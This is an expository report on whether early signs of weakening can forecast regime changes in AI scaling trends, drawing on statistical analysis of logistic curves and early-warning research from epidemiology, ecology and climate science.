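# Can early signs of weakening predict when AI scaling trends will change?

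## What counts as a trend, a regime change and an early sign

Forecasts about artificial intelligence rely heavily on extrapolation. The computing power and data that developers use to train their largest models have grown fairly steadily for years, the models' test results have improved fairly steadily too, and companies and governments plan as if these trends will continue. Because those plans take a long time to carry out, it matters whether observers can see signs that a growth rate is about to change or can detect the change only after it has begun. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, so a warning three months ahead is of little use to a company halfway through building one.

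### Three series and the links between them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers usually measure a language model's training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both are inputs that anyone with access to a developer's records could in principle count. Capability is an output, and researchers infer it from test results because they can't count it directly.

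Scaling laws connect the inputs to a model's error. Researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, record how badly each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a formula to the results. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), $D$ the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants that come out of the fit. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrinks the third, while $E$ stays. For the standard design of language model, training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so extra compute buys a larger model, more data, or some of each. If the supply of data ran out, the third term would stop falling however large the model became.

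Prediction error is only an indirect measure of the ability to do useful tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) related training compute to capability more directly with the line $C = k \log F + b$, where $C$ is a capability score, $F$ is training compute, and $b$ rises as algorithms improve. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so capability would grow roughly half as fast if compute stopped growing. The 0.3 figure is uncertain (they give a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and estimated $k$ from only three families of Meta's Llama models), but it shows why a break in one series need not appear at the same size in another.

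### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

In this report, a trend is a growth pattern stable enough to extrapolate, usually one that forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those at or near the top at their release) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at this rate reaches 5, 25 and 125 in successive years. Equal ratios are the same distance apart on a logarithmic axis, so these points lie on a straight line that climbs by $\log_{10} 5 \approx 0.7$ orders of magnitude a year. The quantity doubles about every 5.2 months ($12 \times \ln 2 / \ln 5$).

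If growth drops to 2.5-fold in the fourth year, the quantity reaches 312.5 instead of 625, and its doubling time lengthens to about nine months. On an ordinary axis, growth still appears to be speeding up, because the quantity rises by 187.5 units, compared with 100 the year before, but on a logarithmic axis the line becomes less steep.

### How capability becomes a number

Two measures of capability carry most of the discussion. The first is the time horizon of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times over. For each system METR fits a curve for the probability $p$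 of success on a task of length $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ equals one half, which is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not describe how long the system can work unattended.

The measure needs tasks hard enough for the best systems to fail, and there are now too few of them. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom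 America, 2026).

The slope of the time-horizon line matters more than its height for studying trend changes, and it also seems more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule out one possible cause, that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

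A constant slope does not guarantee that difficulty rises at a constant rate either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard 228 of METR's tasks are for AI systems and compares this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

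The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%, often within months. Ho and colleagues got round this by fitting all the scores together:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply that benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The published scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful, as Epoch AI explains. A change in the slope of scores over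 time indicates faster or slower progress.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from 2026, disputes that last claim. It argues that the equal spacing of ECI points comes from the choice of S-curve, and that other curves would fit the scores about as well. It adds that benchmark designers aim new tests at whatever current models find hard, so a bend in the line may come from the tests. The objection leaves the ranking of models largely intact, but it applies to claims about rates, including every claim of a regime change in capability. Ho and colleagues found that their scores track the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely ($R^2 = 0.85$), which is some reassurance, though two measures can agree because they share a distortion.

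### Four patterns that look alike

A regime change is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate or level, upward or downward. On a logarithmic chart, a trend is a line $\log y = a + bt$, where $a$ sets the level and $b$ the growth rate. A new point below the line may be scatter, in which case later points land on both sides of the line and neither $a$ nor $b$ has changed. It may be part of a temporary dip, in which several points in a row fall below the line before the series returns to it. Or it may mark a regime change, either a fall in $b$, after which the gap from the old line widens every year, or a one-time fall in $a$, after which the series runs parallel to the old line. The same applies to points above the line, with the signs reversed. A forecaster who mistakes a one-time jump for a change in slope makes an error that grows every year.

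One or two data points cannot show whether capability has jumped once or started growing faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi discussed a recent example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He granted that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Adding a few unreleased models made a steeper slope the better reading. A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. The arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, brought both on most of the measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

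The choice of baseline can also determine whether a change in growth counts as a regime change. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. An analyst could call this a lasting slowdown or the end of one exceptional year, depending on which growth rate they consider normal.

Some apparent changes in a trend come from how progress is measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates covered mostly the same models, and METR attributed the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Epoch AI notes that progress can also look faster if developers split the same progress into more frequent releases. Progress appears to stall when a test has no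 hard questions left.

### Anticipation and detection

An early sign is an observation made before a regime change that raises the estimated probability of that change. Anticipation means using such signs to warn of a change before it happens, and the warning time is the interval between the sign and the change. Detection means recognising a change that has already begun, and the relevant measure is the delay between the start of the change and its recognition.

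In a report published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR tried both to detect a past change in trend and to predict future progress. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This detection came a year after the supposed break, and METR cautioned that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. For the next twelve months it offered only a judgement, that it saw no major obstacle to further progress. It said that its understanding of the possible obstacles had shifted several times during the work and that it had no confidence in this conclusion, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

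Late detection is still useful when the new regime lasts for years, but it cannot help with decisions already made. To inform those decisions, the warning time has to exceed the lead time, which is the interval between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. A method that works for slowdowns also may not work for accelerations. Suppliers may foresee a shortage that causes a slowdown, while a new training technique that speeds up progress may give outsiders no hint before its first results appear.

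### How to score a warning method

Scoring a method requires deciding in advance what counts as an alarm, how large a change counts as a break, and how soon after the alarm the break must come. An alarm followed by a break within that window is a hit. A break without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm without a break in the window is a false alarm. The window matters because someone who predicts a slowdown every year will eventually be right. A more sensitive method tends to catch breaks sooner but also to raise more false alarms.

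Ho and colleagues scored their detection method in this way, using artificial data in which they knew whether and when growth accelerated. With moderate noise, the method flagged a doubling of the growth rate two to three months after it began. In series with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

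The same arithmetic explains why a sign seen before one known break proves little. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{break}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{no break}\mid\text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{break})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{no break})} \times \frac{P(\text{break})}{P(\text{no break})}$$

Searching the months before a famous break will nearly always turn up something unusual, but that only helps estimate the numerator of the first fraction on the right. Estimating the denominator requires counting how often the same sign appeared and no break followed. If a sign is as common in quiet periods as before breaks, the fraction equals one and the sign doesn't help predict a break, even if it preceded every break on record.

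AI hardware provides one case of apparent weakening that belongs in the denominator even though no lasting slowdown followed. Epoch AI reports that the performance an average dollar of spending on AI chips could buy was nearly flat from 2023 to the middle of 2024. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If a long stagnation had followed instead, the flat months would now look like an obvious early sign.

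## How much a growth curve reveals about its own end

The trend itself is an obvious place to look for an early sign. If growth slows a little before it slows a lot, an observer might measure the initial slowdown and predict when the rest will follow. How well this works depends on how large the initial slowdown is compared with the scatter in the data.

### The growth rate on a logistic curve

The standard model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. It solves the equation

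$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where $N$ is the growing quantity (and no longer a number of parameters, as in the scaling law above), $K$ is the ceiling, and $r$ is the growth rate while $N$ is tiny. Dividing both sides by $N$ gives the proportional growth rate, which is the slope of the curve on a logarithmic chart:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

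The slope therefore falls in proportion to $N/K$, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling it has lost 1% of its starting value, and at 10% of the ceiling, 10%. The logistic lies below an exponential that starts out along the same path by exactly the fraction $N/K$, so the two curves stay very close for most of this time.

Absolute growth, $rN(1-N/K)$, is largest when $N = K/2$. This is the inflection point, and on an ordinary axis growth keeps speeding up until then. Solving the equation also gives the time left before the inflection point at $t_0$:

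$$t_0 - t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{K-N}{N}$$

### How small the slowdown is

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. A quantity that starts out growing at that rate has $r = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is $\ln 9 / 1.61 \approx 1.4$ years from the inflection point. A year earlier it was at 2.2% of the ceiling, so it has grown 4.6-fold over the year instead of fivefold. Its average slope on a log scale was 1.53 instead of 1.61, a shortfall of 0.08 a year, or about 5%. The slope at the end of the year is 10% below its initial value, but the average fell less because it includes months when the quantity was much further below its ceiling.

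Now suppose that developers released ten models during that year, and that each lies above or below the curve by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ in natural-log units. A typical model is then off by a factor of about 1.65. If an analyst fits a straight line to the ten points, the standard error of its slope is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

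where $T$ is the length of the window and $n$ the number of models. Here it comes to $0.5 \times 3.46 / 3.16 \approx 0.55$ a year, almost seven times the shortfall that the analyst hopes to see.

The formula comes from ordinary regression, where the standard error of the slope is $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their mean. It assumes that the dates are spread evenly over a window of length $T$, which gives them a variance of $T^2/12$, and that the errors are independent and have the same variance for every model. Models from one developer tend to share design choices and therefore errors, so the effective number of observations is usually smaller than $n$. The comparison also treats the original growth rate as exactly known. Estimating that rate from the four preceding years, with ten models per year, would give it a standard error of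 about 0.07, nearly as large as the shortfall.

The same calculation at other points on the curve gives these figures:

| Share of ceiling | Time to inflection point | Growth over the past year | Shortfall in slope | Shortfall ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 years | 4.96-fold | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 4.6-fold | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.7 years | 4.0-fold | 0.22 | 0.4 |
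| 50% | now | 3.0-fold | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| 83% | one year ago | 1.7-fold | 1.10 | 2.0 |

Statisticians usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors. With these data, the slowdown reaches that size a year after the inflection point. To detect it when the curve is at 10% of its ceiling, the analyst would need about 1,700 models in the year, or a scatter of 0.04 instead of 0.5.

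A longer window helps less than the formula suggests. Over two years at the same rate of releases, the standard error drops to 0.19, but the average shortfall also drops to 0.05, because most of the slowing happened in the recent months. The shortfall is still only about a quarter of a standard error.

### Why small errors move the date so far

Fitting a whole logistic curve instead of comparing slopes doesn't avoid the problem. Three measurements $y_1, y_2, y_3$ at equal intervals are enough to determine a logistic curve exactly. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, write the solution for the ceiling in terms of a "growth metric" $\Delta$:

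$$\Delta = \frac{y_2}{y_3} - \frac{y_1}{y_2}, \qquad K = y_1 + \frac{(y_2-y_1)^2}{y_2\,\Delta}$$

Under pure exponential growth, the two fractions in $\Delta$ are equal, so $\Delta$ is zero. Near the start of a logistic curve, $\Delta$ is close to zero, and the formula for the ceiling divides by $\Delta$.

In the example above, suppose we have measurements of the quantity from two years ago, one year ago and today. If all three are exact, they give the correct ceiling. If the latest one is 5% too high, the estimated ceiling is 3.9 times the true one and the inflection point appears to be 2.3 years away instead of 1.4. If it is 5% too low, the estimated ceiling is 0.55 times the true one and the inflection point appears to be one year away. If it is 7% too high, $\Delta$ is negative and no logistic curve passes through the three points. The example assumed scatter far larger than any of these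 errors.

Prasse and colleagues prove that the ceiling's sensitivity to such errors grows exponentially with the time remaining before the inflection point. As a rule of thumb, they say that nobody can predict an outbreak accurately while its case numbers still lie on a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A series counts as a trend because it follows that same kind of line. They also fitted logistic curves to the first third of the first COVID-19 waves in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched those early data well but gave good forecasts for only about four days. The forecasts failed partly because behaviour and testing changed, which a logistic curve leaves out.

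A visible slowdown may not settle the question either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, modelled COVID-19 in Spain under lockdown and concluded that nobody can forecast the turning point precisely while the epidemic is still expanding. In their model, uninfected people enter confinement at a rate $q$ per day and leave it at a rate $p$, for example because they do essential work or break the rules. The virus spreads at a rate $\beta$, and infected people recover or die at a rate that can be written $\lambda$. Infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - \lambda$. As confinement takes effect, the rate moves towards

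$$\frac{\beta p}{p+q} - \lambda$$

If the new growth rate is negative, infections peak and decline, but if it is positive, they keep growing exponentially at a slower pace. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend alone doesn't show which is happening. It can be what the previous section calls a regime change, in which growth moves to a lower rate but shows no sign of ending.

When there is a peak, it comes this many days after confinement begins:

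$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\frac{\beta q}{\lambda(p+q) - \beta p}$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is the difference between two numbers that are almost equal near the threshold between the two outcomes, so a small error in either one changes the difference by a large proportion. *Predictability*, the preprint of the same work by Castro and colleagues, lists typical values from the Spanish fit: $\beta = 0.425$, $q = 0.062$ and $\lambda = 0.021$ per day. With these values, the formula puts the peak at day 62 if 0.2% of confined people leave confinement each day, and at day 87 if 0.3% do. At 0.33%, cases keep growing until too few uninfected people remain for the virus to spread. Early case counts can't distinguish a daily rate of 0.3% from one of 0.33%.

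With data up to 29 March 2020, the model estimated a 26% chance that infections in Spain would peak under the existing measures. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and infections peaked around 18 April. The estimate assumed the earlier measures, so the peak doesn't prove it wrong. The case shows that a forecast of a turning point depends on decisions people have not yet made.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise on error-free simulated data, and the range of possible paths still widened quickly. The fit did better on the narrower question of whether growth would stop. It gave only a 3% chance that growth would stop, and in the simulated epidemic growth continued.

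Small errors affect forecasts of the final size even more than forecasts of the date. In a simplified model that the Santa Fe Institute published, if mitigation is slightly weaker and reduces the reproduction number by an average factor of 0.975 instead of 0.95, an outbreak lasts about twice as long and typically grows 3,000 times larger.

### Slowdowns that leave no trace in early data

So far the limit has taken effect gradually, which is the favourable case for a forecaster. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace the factor $1 - N/K$ with a general damping term $H(N)$, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as $N$ approaches the ceiling. One possible term is

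$$H(N) = \min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2N}{K}\right)$$

It equals 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Until then, growth is purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements would contain no information about $K$.

Two real processes can grow almost identically at first and then diverge. For example, the first buyers of a new technology may behave differently from the majority who determine how far it eventually spreads. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks, each in a population made up of one group of 10% and another of 90%. The groups' immunity levels and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. Case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast based only on case numbers before day 18 would have been the same for both.

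Fitting a logistic curve to such data still produces a ceiling and a date, but these come from the assumed shape of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that even when the logistic shape is correct, data from the early and middle parts of the curve leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

The errors also tend to put the end of growth too early. Sandberg and colleagues report that fits made before the inflection point tend to place it close to the present and put the ceiling near twice the current level. In one of their simulated outbreaks, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They cite oil as a long-running example. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, forecasters have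 repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising (not all of them relied on fitted S-curves). Similarly, a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. An analyst who refits a logistic curve to a growing series every year should therefore expect repeated false alarms.

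### Trends made of successive S-curves

A steady trend may also consist of several S-curves, each starting as an earlier one levels off. If the components multiply together, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates. The total can then keep growing at the same pace while any one component slows.

Suppose a new technique arrives every two years and each one eventually multiplies performance by 25. On a logarithmic scale, each technique's contribution follows an S-curve and takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect. Total performance then grows fivefold a year on average, since $\sqrt{25} = 5$, and its growth rate stays within about 4% of that average. This holds even though another technique passes its midpoint every two years and its contribution starts to grow more slowly. Someone who tracked only the newest technique would correctly see it slowing, but would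 be wrong to expect total growth to slow as well.

If no new technique followed the last one, total growth would still be at about 86% of its normal rate when that technique reached its midpoint. The rate would fall to about half of normal a year later and about a seventh after another year. Up to its midpoint, the last technique looks just like the earlier ones. It is useful to check whether a successor has started to contribute, but at the midpoint a successor would account for only about 14% of total growth.

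When the contributions of successive S-curves add instead of multiplying, each new curve has to be larger than the last by a constant factor to keep the total on a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the multiplicative idea to language models. They treat capability as the product of a base model and the reasoning ability that developers later train into it. They prove a theorem for $k$ components of this kind:

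$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-i\alpha)}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Here $x$ is time and component $i$ has its inflection point at $x = i\alpha$. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for three periods:

- For $x \le 0$, $f(x)$ lies between one fifth of $e^{kx}e^{-\alpha k(k+1)/2}$ and the whole of it, so growth is exponential at rate $k$.
- For $x$ between $j\alpha$ and $(j+1)\alpha$, with $j$ from 0 to $k-1$, $f(x)$ lies between $\frac{1}{20}e^{-\alpha(k-j+1)(k-j)/2}$ and $e^{-\alpha(k-j-1)(k-j)/2}$.
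- For $x \ge k\alpha$, $f(x)$ lies between $\frac{1}{4}$ and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

In the middle period, $f(x)$ is roughly $\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$. As in the logistic derivation above, each component's contribution to the growth rate is 1 minus the share of its own ceiling that it has reached, so the total growth rate is $k$ minus the sum of those shares. It starts at $k$, falls by about 1 as each component saturates, and ends near zero. With five components, the growth rate falls by a fifth when the first one levels off.

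Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart, such growth is a line that bends steadily downwards, so a fixed set of components doesn't produce a lasting trend. New components have to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude that exponential growth ends without further breakthroughs.

The theorem assumes that the components multiply, that they all follow logistic curves with the same growth rate and ceiling, and that their inflection points are evenly spaced. It also fixes the number of components in advance, though that number is what a forecaster would most like to know. Ge and colleagues say the multiplicative assumption still needs substantial validation. They also fitted a two-component version to METR's time horizons, and the section on predicted plateaus compares that forecast with later results. Scaling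 laws can also have several bends, and the section on controlled experiments covers these "broken" scaling laws.

### When curvature does help

Daily measurements with a scatter of 0.1 would, by the standard-error formula, give a standard error of about 0.02 over a year. That is small enough to clearly detect the 0.08 shortfall at 10% of the ceiling, provided that errors are independent from day to day and the estimate of the earlier growth rate is reliable. Predicting a date from such an early bend would still require knowing the form of the damping.

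More frequent data also shorten the delay in detecting a turning point. The Toronto area had two waves of SARS in 2003, and *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits them as successive S-curves. With daily case counts, the method could detect the three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. Estimates of the second wave's final size took about as long to settle. The estimate from data up to 25 May, a day after the last turning point, was 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled near 249, just outside the first range.

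Analysts can use the growth metric of Prasse and colleagues to judge when a fit has become worth using, because the metric needs only past data. If it doubles between two dates, they can expect estimates of the growth rate, ceiling and inflection point to become about twice as accurate. In the four COVID-19 waves, errors in the growth rate and inflection date followed this pattern closely, and errors in the ceiling followed it reasonably well except in South Africa. The method assumes that the series is approximately logistic.

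Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing data, though a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues gives weaker support for this than its average estimates suggest. They simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements before the inflection point. Over 500 repetitions, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it. But they had assumed at the start that any ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is already 1. Knowing the growth rate also didn't make the estimates any less spread out.

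Knowing the ceiling independently helps far more, because the analyst can then calculate the share $N/K$ instead of inferring it from a faint bend. In the running example, with the same scatter of 0.5, a single model at 10% of a known ceiling is enough to place the inflection point between 1.0 and 1.7 years away, whereas ten models gave almost no information about it when the ceiling was unknown.

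Some ceilings are fixed by definition, such as 100% on a benchmark or the whole population in an epidemic, but growth may stop below them. An epidemic can end well before everyone has caught the disease, and how many people catch it depends on how contagious it is, which is uncertain early on. Any error in the estimated ceiling makes the predicted date of the inflection point wrong too. If the true ceiling in the example were ten times higher than the analyst believed, the inflection point would come about a year and a half later than predicted.

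## Warning signals in ecosystems, climate and financial markets

Scatter around a trend made its slope harder to measure in the earlier calculations, but in some systems the scatter also changes before an abrupt shift. As a lake, a population or a part of the climate approaches the point where its present state breaks down, random fluctuations around that state can grow larger and take longer to fade. Researchers have looked for this pattern in ecosystems, climate records, brains and stock markets, and recently in the spread of electric cars. If it also appeared in AI data, it might warn of a regime change before the trend line bent.

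### From a weaker restoring force to larger fluctuations

The theory starts from a stable state, meaning one to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Let $x$ be the distance from that state. Close to it, the return follows approximately

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda x, \qquad \lambda < 0$$

so a disturbance shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$. After a time $1/|\lambda|$, the return time, about 37% of it is left.

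Now suppose that some outside condition, such as pollution or harvesting, changes slowly and weakens the force that pulls the system back. The simplest model of this is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p - z^2$$

where $z$ is the state of the system and $p$ is the slowly falling condition. The system has a stable state at $z = \sqrt{p}$ and an unstable one at $z = -\sqrt{p}$. Differentiating the right-hand side at the stable state gives $\lambda = -2\sqrt{p}$. The return time is therefore 0.5 when $p = 1$ and 5 when $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0$ the two states merge and disappear, and $z$ falls away to wherever the next stable state lies, if there is one. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. The lengthening of the return time on the way there is critical slowing down, which physicists first described in magnets, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological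 Time-Series*, recount.

Few people can push a lake out of balance and time its recovery, but weather and other accidents disturb it constantly. If an observer measures $x$ at regular intervals $\Delta t$, the measurements form a first-order autoregressive series:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varphi = e^{\lambda \Delta t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of each deviation that survives to the next measurement. It also equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one after it. If the variance $V$ of $x$ is steady, it must satisfy $V = \varphi^2 V + \sigma^2$, which gives

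$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

When $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from $1.33\sigma^2$ to $5.26\sigma^2$, and the return time rises from 1.4 intervals to 9.5. Slower recovery therefore raises both autocorrelation and variance. Variance is the more ambiguous signal because it also rises when the shocks get stronger and the restoring force stays the same.

### Measuring the indicators

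Analysts first remove the long-term trend, usually by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, and keep the residuals. They slide a window along the residuals, often half as long as the record, and calculate the autocorrelation and variance inside it at each position. Finally they measure how consistently each indicator rises with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of values in which the later one is higher, $D$ counts the pairs in which it is lower, and $n$ is the number of values. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, give the example of the series 2, 4, 3, 8. Five of its six pairs rise and one falls, so $\tau = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. A series that only rises scores 1.

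Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the indicators drift smoothly and can reach a high tau by chance. Analysts therefore compare the observed tau with values from artificial series with no approaching transition. Wen and colleagues made theirs by shuffling the residuals 1,000 times.

Skipping the first step produces false alarms in whole classes of systems. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated twelve simple forms of growth and decay with two kinds of noise. None of these forms can undergo an abrupt transition, yet autocorrelation and standard deviation both rose clearly in eleven of the combinations, including exponential and logistic growth with noise of constant absolute size.

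This happens because a steepening curve rises more within each window. With Jäger and Füllsack's settings for exponential growth, the slope inside a window adds little to the spread at the start of the series but more than the noise does at the end. This alone raises the autocorrelation from about 0.2 to 0.7, although the noise is uncorrelated. Every method of detrending they tried removed the false signals. Both indicators also rose in raw global temperature data, but not after they subtracted a moving average.

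Taking logarithms of AI data achieves part of this. If models scatter around an exponential trend by a constant percentage, the logarithms scatter around a straight line by a constant amount, and that combination produced no false signal in the simulations. A trend that bends on the logarithmic scale would need further detrending.

### Tests on populations and lakes

Laboratory populations are well suited to testing warning signals, because the experimenter controls the slow change and can repeat it. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, kept a single-celled predator in small tubes and fed it 300 prey a day. In 26 tubes they reduced the food to nothing over 10, 15 or 20 days, and in another 11 they kept it constant. They counted and measured the predators daily and tested 127 combinations of seven indicators, two of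 which were based on body size. A combination raised an alarm when it exceeded its running average by a set number of standard deviations.

With a threshold of one standard deviation, signals appeared up to 16 days before the population lost its ability to sustain itself, but over 50% were false positives. At two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, while true positives reached up to 65%. If these percentages are false-alarm and hit rates, an alarm at two standard deviations would multiply the odds of a break by up to about 6.5. If one period in ten contained a break, that alarm would raise its probability from 10% to about 42%. At one standard deviation, even a method that caught every break could raise it to only about 18%.

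Much of this success came from body size, which was included in 85% of the most reliable combinations at the higher threshold. Clements and Ozgul had biological reasons to expect hungry predators to shrink. That expectation depended on knowledge of the particular system, whereas critical slowing down is appealing because it should work without such knowledge.

Warning signals performed much worse outdoors. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, analysed plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. Accuracy was limited even though they gave each technique the detrending method that worked best for it on the lakes with transitions. The best technique, which pooled several series from each lake, classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with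 yearly data (95% interval for the yearly figure: 47% to 87%). The standard moving-window method, applied to single series, classified only 29% correctly with yearly data. A machine-learning model detected 92% of transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the series without one.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that many abrupt shifts in the lakes were not critical transitions. They examined animal and plant plankton separately in each lake, and only four of these eighteen cases met their criteria, which included a sudden jump in response to a small change in conditions. The theory gives no particular reason to expect a warning in the other fourteen.

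Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) showed in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that standard models of a bee colony exhibit critical slowing down as bee mortality rises. In simulations, however, the indicators became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and few colonies decline steadily for that long before collapsing. A one-year record gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate.

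They then compared temperature records from five hives that mites destroyed with five that survived. A common score for this is the AUC, the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen collapsing case above a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing scores 0.5. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, did best at 0.66. But in all ten hives, including the five survivors, it eventually crossed the alarm threshold that Proverbio and colleagues derived for it. Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, but rising indicators were clearly common in healthy colonies too.

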